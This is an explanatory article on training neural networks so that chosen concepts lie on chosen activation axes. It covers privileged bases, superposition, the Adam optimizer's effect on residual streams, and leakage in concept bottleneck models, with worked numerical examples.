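# Training Neural Networks to Place Chosen Concepts on Chosen Axes

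## What it means for a concept to lie on an axis

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights that connect one layer to the next until the outputs are good, but it doesn't specify what any single number in the middle layers stands for. A network that grades knee X-rays may well compute whether the image contains a bone spur, but it usually spreads that information over many numbers, each of which also carries other information. Anyone who wants to read or change the information about bone spurs has to search for it first.

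Some researchers decide in advance which number should carry which concept and build or train the network accordingly, instead of searching for the concept afterwards. By 2009, engineers had built face and animal recognisers that predicted named attributes first and then the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) recounts this earlier work and revived the approach for deep networks. Researchers have since applied it to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has a built-in layer of concepts and was trained on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

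Placing a concept on a known axis would let a monitor track it by reading one number and let an operator control it by changing one number. But "on a known axis" can mean several different things, and a network can satisfy one of these meanings while failing the others.

### Activations, units and directions

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. Each number is the value of one unit, often called a neuron. Just as a vector of two numbers is a point on a plane, a vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the same arithmetic applies. Each unit has its own axis, which is the direction in which only that unit's value changes.

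A concept is a property of the input or output that a person can name and recognise, such as "red" or "legal text". Much of the field assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption exactly: if two concepts are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The assumption does not always hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists counterexamples and treats the assumption as a useful approximation.

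Axis alignment is the special case in which one known axis, or a small known set of axes, represents the concept. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A concept can lie exactly on a unit's axis without the unit being monosemantic, because another concept may share that axis.

When a concept's direction is unknown, researchers look for it after training. One method is a probe, a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict the concept from the frozen network's activations. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each of these directions stands for one concept.

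Two further tools, steering and ablation, change what a model does. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, typically by adding or subtracting a multiple of a concept's direction, to strengthen or weaken the concept in the output. Ablation removes what units carry by setting them or their weights to zero. Steering works along any known direction, but ablating a unit removes a concept completely and leaves others intact only if the unit carries the whole concept and nothing else.

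### Rotating a layer without changing the network

Suppose a layer has two units, with concept A on the axis of unit 1 and concept B on the axis of unit 2. An input with A at strength 2 and B at strength 1 then gives the activation vector h = (2, 1). If the next weight matrix, W, is the identity, the first output is the strength of A, 2, and the second is the strength of B, 1.

Suppose we now rotate the layer by 30 degrees. The cosine of 30° is about 0.87 and the sine is 0.5, so the rotation R turns (a, b) into (0.87a − 0.5b, 0.5a + 0.87b). The activation vector (2, 1) becomes (1.23, 1.87). To compensate, we replace W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Since RᵀR is the identity, WRᵀRh = Wh. The outputs are 2 and 1 again, and the two networks' outputs also match on every other input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

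Inside, they differ. In the rotated network A alone, at strength 1, gives (0.87, 0.5), and B alone gives (−0.5, 0.87). Unit 1 therefore carries 0.87 of A and, in magnitude, 0.5 of B. Ablating it damages both:

| Input | Outputs (A, B) after ablating unit 1, original network | Outputs (A, B) after ablating unit 1, rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.43 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0, 1 | 0.43, 0.75 |
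| A = 2, B = 1 | 0, 1 | 0.93, 1.62 |

In the original network, the ablation removes A and leaves B intact. In the rotated network, it leaves a quarter of A, removes a quarter of B's strength, and causes each concept to add a false signal of 0.43 to the other's output. Subtracting each activation vector's component along (0.87, 0.5) removes A from the rotated network as cleanly as ablation did in the original, but one has to know that direction.

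Steering a model towards a concept ordinarily takes a vector with an entry for every unit in the layer. If the concept lies on an axis, changing one coordinate can be enough. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trained a 303-million-parameter language model and steered it towards writing about California by adding a number to a single coordinate.

Large language models allow the rotation as well. Most of them are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate this whole stream by any angle, in all its dimensions at once, and leave the model's outputs unchanged. The first layer writes rotated vectors into the stream. Each later block's input weights undo the rotation, its output weights apply it again, and the last weight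 matrix undoes it for good. (They wanted the result for compression: after a suitable rotation they could slice off the least important coordinates.)

The theorem covers transformers that normalise each vector by dividing it by its length. The common alternative, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average over all units. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this subtraction singles out the direction in which all units are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Even without this change, the special direction is a diagonal, so it favours no individual unit.

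### Why a nonlinearity fixes the axes

The compensation worked because there was only a matrix between the rotation and its reversal. Most networks also contain nonlinearities, fixed functions that act on each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative values with zero.

Adding a ReLU between the two-unit layer and the next weights changes nothing in the original network, because the strengths of A and B are never negative. In the rotated network, B alone gives (−0.5, 0.87), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0.87). Rotating back gives 0.43 for A and 0.75 for B, the same damage that ablating unit 1 causes.

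No other matrix can correct the outputs for all three inputs, which are A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Only one matrix returns the right outputs for both A alone and B alone. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the rotated activations are (0.37, 1.37). The ReLU leaves these unchanged, and that matrix returns 0.42 and 1.33 instead of 1 and 1.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes a later matrix can undo. Without a nonlinearity, it can undo any invertible change. With ReLU, it can undo only reordering the units and rescaling each one by a positive factor, neither of which moves a concept off an axis.

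They also tried it on a small image classifier with a baseline accuracy of about 87 percent. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. The classifier lost far less accuracy after a reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly reports that retraining could not reverse a random rotation of the first layer, and that accuracy fell significantly.

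A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the optimizer treats differently from rotated ones. The units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts there. The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but the optimizer might, since popular optimizers scale their steps separately for each coordinate.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, with nonlinearities designed to act along directions other than the unit axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and not around the unit axes. So activations align with single units only because ordinary nonlinearities act on each unit separately.

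A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to lie on axes but does not guarantee it, and in practice the alignment is only partial. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the default axes of 12 language models were more meaningful than random axes but much less meaningful than the best available ones.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

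Part of the reason is that there are too few axes. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that the directions can all be at right angles if there are no more represented concepts than dimensions, but have to overlap if there are more.

Suppose a layer with two units must hold three concepts, all equally important and equally rare. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept off, take the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5, the cosine of 120°. This −0.5 is the interference between the two concepts. If the three directions are the columns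 of a matrix W, then WᵀW contains all these products, with ones on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likewise uses the off-diagonal entries to show how much the concepts overlap.

How much harm this does depends on what occurs together:

- With only concept 1 active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU on the readings turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
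- With concepts 1 and 2 both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the last, but both real concepts come out at half strength.
- With all three active, the directions add up to zero and nothing is left to read.

The triangle is a good trade-off when concepts are rare. If each concept appears independently in 5 percent of inputs, about 95 percent of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and the layer handles those without error. If each appears in half of all inputs, the figure drops to 43 percent.

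For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues derive a loss in which each dropped concept adds 1 and each ordered pair of concepts adds the square of its interference. The triangle has six such pairs, each adding 0.25, so its loss is 1.5 and the network does better to drop the third concept. Shortening the three directions can lower the loss to 1 at best, which equals the loss from dropping one. Keeping all three is better only when a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero.

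A two-dimensional layer has only two axes, so no rotation can give each of three concepts its own axis. If the concepts form a triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart and concept 1 on axis 1, unit 1 has a weight of 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. The network could instead put concepts 2 and 3 at opposite ends of axis 2, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues also observed. Every concept would then lie on an axis, but unit 2 would be polysemantic, and ablating it would remove both concepts. Larger layers can fit many more concepts than they have axes, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A designer who forbids superposition gives up that capacity.

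The converse does not hold, because a layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. The rotated two-unit layer had room for both of its concepts but still mixed them. Barez and colleagues cite a demonstration by Lecomte and colleagues that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough units for every concept.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A researcher may want each axis, or unit, to carry one concept, whichever concept that turns out to be. Disentanglement losses and sparsity constraints serve this aim. They encourage a network to represent concepts separately without specifying the concepts, so somebody still has to inspect the units afterwards and name them.

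Choosing which concept goes on which axis is a separate task, in which the designer decides beforehand that, for example, unit 1 is for "red". Methods for doing this include rotations, anchoring penalties and gradient routing, which lets only chosen units learn from chosen data. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) first rescale and decorrelate a layer's activations. Because the activations stay decorrelated and equally scaled under any further rotation, they can then pick the rotation that brings labelled concepts onto their assigned axes.

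Assigning a concept to an axis does not necessarily keep other concepts off it. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained a small autoencoder on colours and anchored red to the first of its four axes. When they zeroed that axis's weights, the reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.33, as they intended. The error for cyan also rose, by 0.34, because cyan had settled on the same axis. The model still reconstructed lime and purple as well as before.

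A concept can also lie on an axis that the model does not use for its output. Suppose the two-unit example has a third unit that duplicates A, and the next weights read A from the duplicate. Concept A still lies on axis 1, and a probe on unit 1 reads it perfectly, but ablating unit 1 does not change the output. The duplicate is harmless to someone who only wants to monitor A, but it prevents them from removing A by ablating unit 1.

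When a network predicts concepts only as a side task, editing a predicted concept doesn't change the final answer, as Koh and colleagues note. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that probes, similarly, can find information that plays no part in the network's behaviour. Concept bottlenecks and interchange intervention training aim to make the network use the concept. A concept bottleneck computes the output from the concept units alone. Interchange intervention training swaps a unit's value between two inputs and trains the network until its output changes as it should.

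## How much a network's axes mean when nobody chooses them

Placing a concept on a chosen axis is worthwhile only if ordinary training doesn't already do something similar. De Varda and colleagues distinguish two ways an axis can be meaningful. It can recur, meaning that separately trained networks develop units that respond alike, even if nobody can tell what those units respond to. Or it can match a property people can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Monitoring or removing a particular concept requires the second kind of meaning.

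The activation function (the nonlinearity applied to each unit), the normalisation of each layer and the optimizer can each make ordinary training favour single units over mixtures of units. Researchers have tested each of these by applying a rotation or by replacing it with a version that treats all directions equally.

### Activation functions

Retraining cannot undo a random rotation placed before a nonlinearity. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal measured how much this increases error. They took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy and rotated and froze its layers one after another, retraining the rest each time. The error rose about as much as if they had left those layers at random weights.

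That experiment shows that the later layers depend on the trained axes, but not that activations gather around them. Bird built the Spotlight Resonance Method to test whether they do. It takes two of the directions along which the activation function acts and sweeps a cone through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle it measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone, which in the main example reaches about 26 degrees to either side of its centre. If activations gather around these directions, the share rises each time the cone passes one, and if their distribution is unrelated to the directions, it stays level.

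Bird used it to show that activations cluster around the nonlinearity's directions. In an autoencoder with 24 units and 48 such directions, the count was low everywhere before training. After training, it rose near those directions and fell between them. The network had no activation function just before the measured layer, so the function could not have aligned the activations directly. Bird also trained with plain momentum gradient descent and no normalisation, which leaves the activation function as the likely cause. The clustering was uneven. In some planes the count varied by about 90 percent of the dataset, and in many others it stayed near zero. Bird acknowledges that clustering over a whole dataset doesn't prove that a unit represents a concept, though tests on labelled subsets found some units that do.

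Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use a proof in *Contravariance Theory* to explain why separately trained networks might share such axes. They distinguish two kinds of match between networks that solve the same task. In a weak match, a single matrix plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's. In a strong match, each unit in one network matches one unit in the other, apart from rescaling.

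Their first theorem says that if two networks match weakly both before and after a ReLU, then the units that the task uses match strongly. Each ReLU puts a crease in the next layer's values where its unit crosses zero. A matrix can turn or stretch a crease but cannot remove it, so the two networks' creases must coincide, and the units that made them must match.

The harder the task, the more units must match. If a layer has 1,000 units and no network of the same design can solve the task using fewer than 600 of them, at least 60 percent of the units must match. A second theorem starts from a weak match at the final layer alone and derives matches in earlier layers, but it assumes that the networks have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi leave the question of how closely real networks meet that condition to future work. Even when two networks share an axis exactly, a person may not be able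 to name what it represents.

### Normalisation, Adam and the residual stream

Large transformers have a few residual stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though the stream's axes should in theory be arbitrary. If features had random directions, their magnitude would be spread over many coordinates, so something must be favouring the axes.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates. They measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavy tails. If activations are sums of features with random directions, their coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution. The model's kurtosis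 was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

They suspected normalisation first. LayerNorm subtracts the average and also multiplies each unit by its own learned factor, called a gain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains among the parts of a transformer that stop neighbouring weights from absorbing a rotation, since rescaling coordinates and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating first. (In a finished model, multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix avoids this problem.) Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with one gain for all units. It performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

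Rounding errors were another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers. But rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss. Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails moved from the stream's coordinates to the rotated coordinates the layers computed in. When every connection had a different rotation, the tails almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need favoured axes to learn.

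That left the optimizer, Adam. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient. Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of how large that coordinate's gradients have been, so on the first step every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. If the gradient is (1, 0), Adam moves along the first axis. If the problem is rotated by 30 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.87, 0.5), but Adam moves equally along both axes, at 45 degrees. Gradient descent would move at 30 degrees, so it would end up at the same place as before, rotated by 30 degrees.

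Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the likely cause by elimination, without testing it directly. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested it in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Because only the optimizer differed, this is strong evidence that Adam is the cause in a model of that size.

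High kurtosis doesn't show that coordinates are meaningful, though. Making one of 1,280 normally distributed coordinates 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. A model could therefore have high kurtosis even if its one large coordinate represented nothing a person could name and the other 1,279 were arbitrary. Caples and Neuhaus had only early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the large coordinates.

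Training without Adam is possible but may be slower. In one experiment, gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated, so its dependence on the axes seems to be part of why it works. Elhage and colleagues found rotations harmless, but they rotated only the activations passing in and out of the stream, so the two results needn't conflict. Muon and Shampoo, two newer optimizers, are practical alternatives to Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a model whose weights are the product of two matrices, where a rotation can be inserted between them. Muon and Shampoo treat all such rotations alike, as gradient descent does, while Adam and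 RMSProp do not.

### Twelve language models against their own rotations

De Varda and colleagues measured meaning more directly, in 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The models come from six families (GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer). For each target, such as a unit in another model or a grammaticality label, they found the single residual-stream axis that correlated best with it on one set of inputs, then measured the correlation on held-out inputs. They repeated the search after rotating the model's activations at random, which preserves every distance between activation vectors. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the held-out correlation.

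The average correlation between a model's units and those of other models fell slightly, from 0.27 with the native axes to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Two copies of Pythia trained from different random seeds matched each other better, at 0.30, but rotation reduced their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

In the comparison with brains, the targets were small regions within the language areas of people who read 627 sentences in a scanner. The correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and it fell for every model in both. These correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even the most reliable regions, which the researchers selected for this test, correlated with themselves across sessions at only about 0.09 and 0.13.

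The linguistic features come closest to what a person would call a concept:

| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models in which native axes did better | Score under the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammaticality, 12 constructions | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
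| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column comes from a search for the rotation that puts the features on single axes as well as possible. The best rotation beat the native axes on every target in every model, by a wide margin for features and other models' units and by a smaller one for the brain data. This is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". When they included all the language-responsive regions of the brain, random axes scored 0.037 in the first experiment, the native axes 0.044, and the best axes 0.057. The native score is about a third of the way from random to best, and the second experiment gives a similar fraction.

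A single rotation worked for all the linguistic features at once, about as well as a separate rotation for each. This isn't very surprising, since there were only 23 labels and ratings to place and the models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Any method that places concepts during training should therefore be compared with a rotation fitted afterwards, using labels, to a model that trained normally. Beating the native axes of the residual stream is a lower bar, because they are only slightly better than random ones.

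De Varda and colleagues also trained linear models to predict each feature from all the units together. The weights were concentrated on fewer units in the native basis than after any random rotation they tried. This could reduce interference between features, though they did not test that.

### Do the theory and the measurements conflict?

Yamins and Nayebi extended their theorems to transformers and got a different result for each component. The nonlinear hidden units of the feed-forward blocks have privileged axes. Attention uses parallel heads to bring information from other tokens into each token's vector. Two networks can match head by head, but only up to coordinate changes within a head that preserve its computation. For the residual stream, the theory gives only a weak match, with no privileged axes.

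De Varda and colleagues measured only the residual stream, and they found a small preference for the native axes there, where the theory gives no reason to expect one. This counts against a practical prediction that Yamins and Nayebi draw from the theorems, that tests which match residual coordinates one by one will miss the privileged structure, because such a test detected a faint version of it in language models. The result doesn't contradict the theorems themselves, which concern what the task and the architecture force on a network, so an optimizer could still add a preference.

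The timing also suggests that the effect comes from training. De Varda and colleagues followed Pythia models of five sizes through 29 checkpoints, comparing two runs at each size. The advantage of native over random axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the growth came after roughly the first 60 billion tokens, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint. They suggest that because Adam scales each weight's update separately, some residual coordinates come to receive most of their input from a few feed-forward units and so respond to the same things as those units. Nobody has yet checked whether the best-matched coordinates are the ones that receive their input this way.

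Neither paper ran the rotation test on feed-forward units in language models, where the theory predicts a much stronger effect, but work on vision provides some indirect evidence. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied the question in brains and artificial networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. De Varda and colleagues, who took their matching procedure from this line of work, report that the native axes of convolutional image networks, which have a nonlinearity on each unit, come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. But the image networks differ from language models in both task and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity.

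A direction can also be important in a transformer without being an axis. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, all larger than those of de Varda and colleagues. Guda measured activations relative to the direction that the last weight matrix uses to score the token the model is about to predict. Variation close to that direction was highly structured, and disrupting it immediately changed the output. The direction changes with the predicted token and generally involves many units rather than just one.

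### Whether separate runs agree

Labels for one network's units probably can't be reused for another's, because separately trained networks don't seem to learn the same units, even in a different order. In 2023 there was some evidence that they do. When researchers reordered the units of one wide image network to match another's and averaged the two sets of weights, the resulting network still worked well. But Brown, Vyas and Bansal found that averaging also improved with width when they didn't reorder the units, because wide networks tolerate noise better. The correlation between the best-matched units hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and in all but the narrowest networks it was lower between trained networks than between untrained ones.

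Yamins and Nayebi note that larger comparisons of vision networks have since found unit-by-unit matches clearly above chance. These matches are still far from showing that the networks share a set of axes.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a starker disagreement in the residual stream, where separately trained transformers compute the same function in bases that differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. If the rotation were perfectly uniform, native axes would match across models no better than rotated ones, but de Varda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 for native axes and 0.25 for rotated ones. In practice, that difference is too small to help much in carrying a label from one model's unit to another's. Fitting the rotation works far better. McCann estimated one matrix from a single batch of activations and used it to move steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder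 dictionaries between models without retraining.

Researchers can also make runs agree in advance. Brown, Vyas and Bansal trained one image network, copied its early blocks into a second, froze them and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing two blocks was enough to substantially raise the match between units in the two networks. This makes the axes repeatable, but the first network's training still determines which concepts they carry.

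## Concept bottlenecks, where each unit is trained on a label

Ordinary training seldom puts a nameable concept on a single unit, and the most direct remedy is to label the concepts during training. A concept bottleneck model has a layer with one unit per concept. People label each training input with the concepts it contains, training pushes each unit towards its label, and the network computes its answer from those units alone. Koh and colleagues converted ordinary networks by resizing one layer to match the number of concepts and adding a loss (a measure of error that training reduces) for each concept. After training, the model predicts the concepts itself and no longer needs the labels.

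### Two losses and three training schedules

The network has an encoder, which turns the input into concept scores, and an output layer or small output network, which turns the scores into an answer. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the task loss measures how far the answer is from the correct one. The information that passes through the bottleneck depends on how the two parts are trained on these losses.

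Independent training fits the encoder and the output layer separately. The encoder learns to predict the labels, and the output layer learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The output layer therefore never learns to use any extra information the encoder's scores may carry. The drawback is that, after training, the output layer receives the encoder's imperfect scores instead of the true labels it was trained on.

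Sequential training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the output layer on the encoder's scores. The output layer can adapt to the encoder's typical mistakes, but it can also use any other information in the scores.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses. Because the task loss also changes the encoder, training favours scores that carry extra information useful for the task. At λ = 0, no loss trains the units to match their concepts, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

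Koh and colleagues compared the three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The photographs come from a dataset called CUB, now the standard benchmark for these models.

| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
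|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck added 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points of error. The concept units got about 3 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9 percent for linear probes on the standard network.

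### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a knee model has three concept units and a linear output layer with these (invented) weights:

grade = 0.2 + 1.0 × spur + 1.2 × narrowing + 0.4 × calcification

For one X-ray, the scores are 0.9 for a bone spur, 0.5 for narrowing and 0.1 for calcification. The grade is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.04 = 1.74, which rounds to 2. A radiologist notices that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets that unit to 0. The grade becomes 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.84, which rounds to 1. The grade changes by the unit's weight times the change in its score, and the contributions of the other two units stay the same.

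Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others with no concepts corrected, but it did best with all ten corrected, which makes sense because its output network had trained on true values. A joint model with a small λ got slightly worse after correction.

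The sequential and joint bird models passed raw scores, not yet converted to probabilities, to the output layer. A raw score has no natural value for "yes", so Koh and colleagues corrected a concept by setting its score to the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Corrections worked better in a joint model that passed on probabilities, but its error before correction was higher, at 22.4 percent.

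### How a score carries more than its concept

Leakage is information that a unit carries beyond the concept it is named after. It can explain why a model's predictions get worse when its units are set to the correct values.

Suppose that a bone spur adds 2 to the grade and swelling adds 1, but nobody has labelled swelling. The model has one concept unit, for spurs, and its output layer computes 4 × score − 0.4. The four kinds of patient are equally common:

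| Spur | Swelling | True grade | Score of the spur unit | Model's grade | Grade after entering the true spur value (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.4 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.85 | 3 | 3.6 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the unit correctly identifies whether every patient has a spur. The grades are also all correct, even though knowing only whether there is a spur leaves two possible grades for each patient. The size of the score also encodes swelling, which determines the grade. But when a clinician merely confirms a spur, this raises a correct grade of 2 above the top of the scale.

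The concept loss penalises a score of 0.60 for a patient with a spur, but when λ is small the gain on the task outweighs the penalty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training on a label pushes a unit towards being sufficient but does little to make it minimal.

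Leakage can occur even when the task loss never reaches the encoder. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct label was always "no". They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. True labels would have given 50 percent accuracy, but the scores gave 69 percent. The "is a 4" score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also contains some information about where the image lies relative to the others.

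This can happen even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues also made concepts by splitting the images at random and labeling one side of each split "true". With 100 such concepts, the soft scores predicted odd or even with 92 percent accuracy, and the hard yes-or-no values with 78 percent.

In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels and units for only two of them. After joint training, it predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network given the true values of the two labelled concepts reached only 0.875. Each of the two units predicted the unlabelled concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Concept whitening, which decorrelates the units, didn't prevent leakage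 either.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. Their concepts-task leakage score, CTL, for one concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(score, answer) − I(true concept, answer)] / H(answer))

where I is mutual information and H(answer) is the uncertainty in the answer. In the spur example the four equally likely grades give an uncertainty of 2 bits. The true spur label supplies 1 bit and the unit's score supplies both, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A companion score, for interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much two learned scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

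A model can have perfect accuracy and still leak. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of three-dimensional shapes, and both were 100 percent accurate on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model kept its task accuracy, but the other's fell to 67 points below that of an output layer trained on true concepts. The leakage scores differed between the two models. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

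Removing concepts from the training set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear output layer for a task that wasn't linear increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. A larger λ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and when λ was above about 10, the models began to learn the task badly.

Another measure, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), ranks concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the answer, then checks whether the learned scores predict the answer better than the true values do. In one of the paper's examples, a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) used trained classifiers to estimate the extra information, and found that the choice of classifier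 affects how stable the estimate is. They tested mainly on synthetic data.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based concept model had a CTL of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a plain bottleneck, because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from the concepts. Deliberately entering wrong concept values helps to catch this. If the output depends on the concept units, accuracy should rise with correct values and fall with wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses both tests and reports that models with fewer routes around their concepts respond more strongly to each.

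### What the bird units respond to

Leakage is hard to see in the bird benchmark because Koh and colleagues replaced each photograph's labels with the majority vote for its species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's legs are hidden. An encoder can score perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. Each knee X-ray has its own labels, so that dataset doesn't allow this shortcut.

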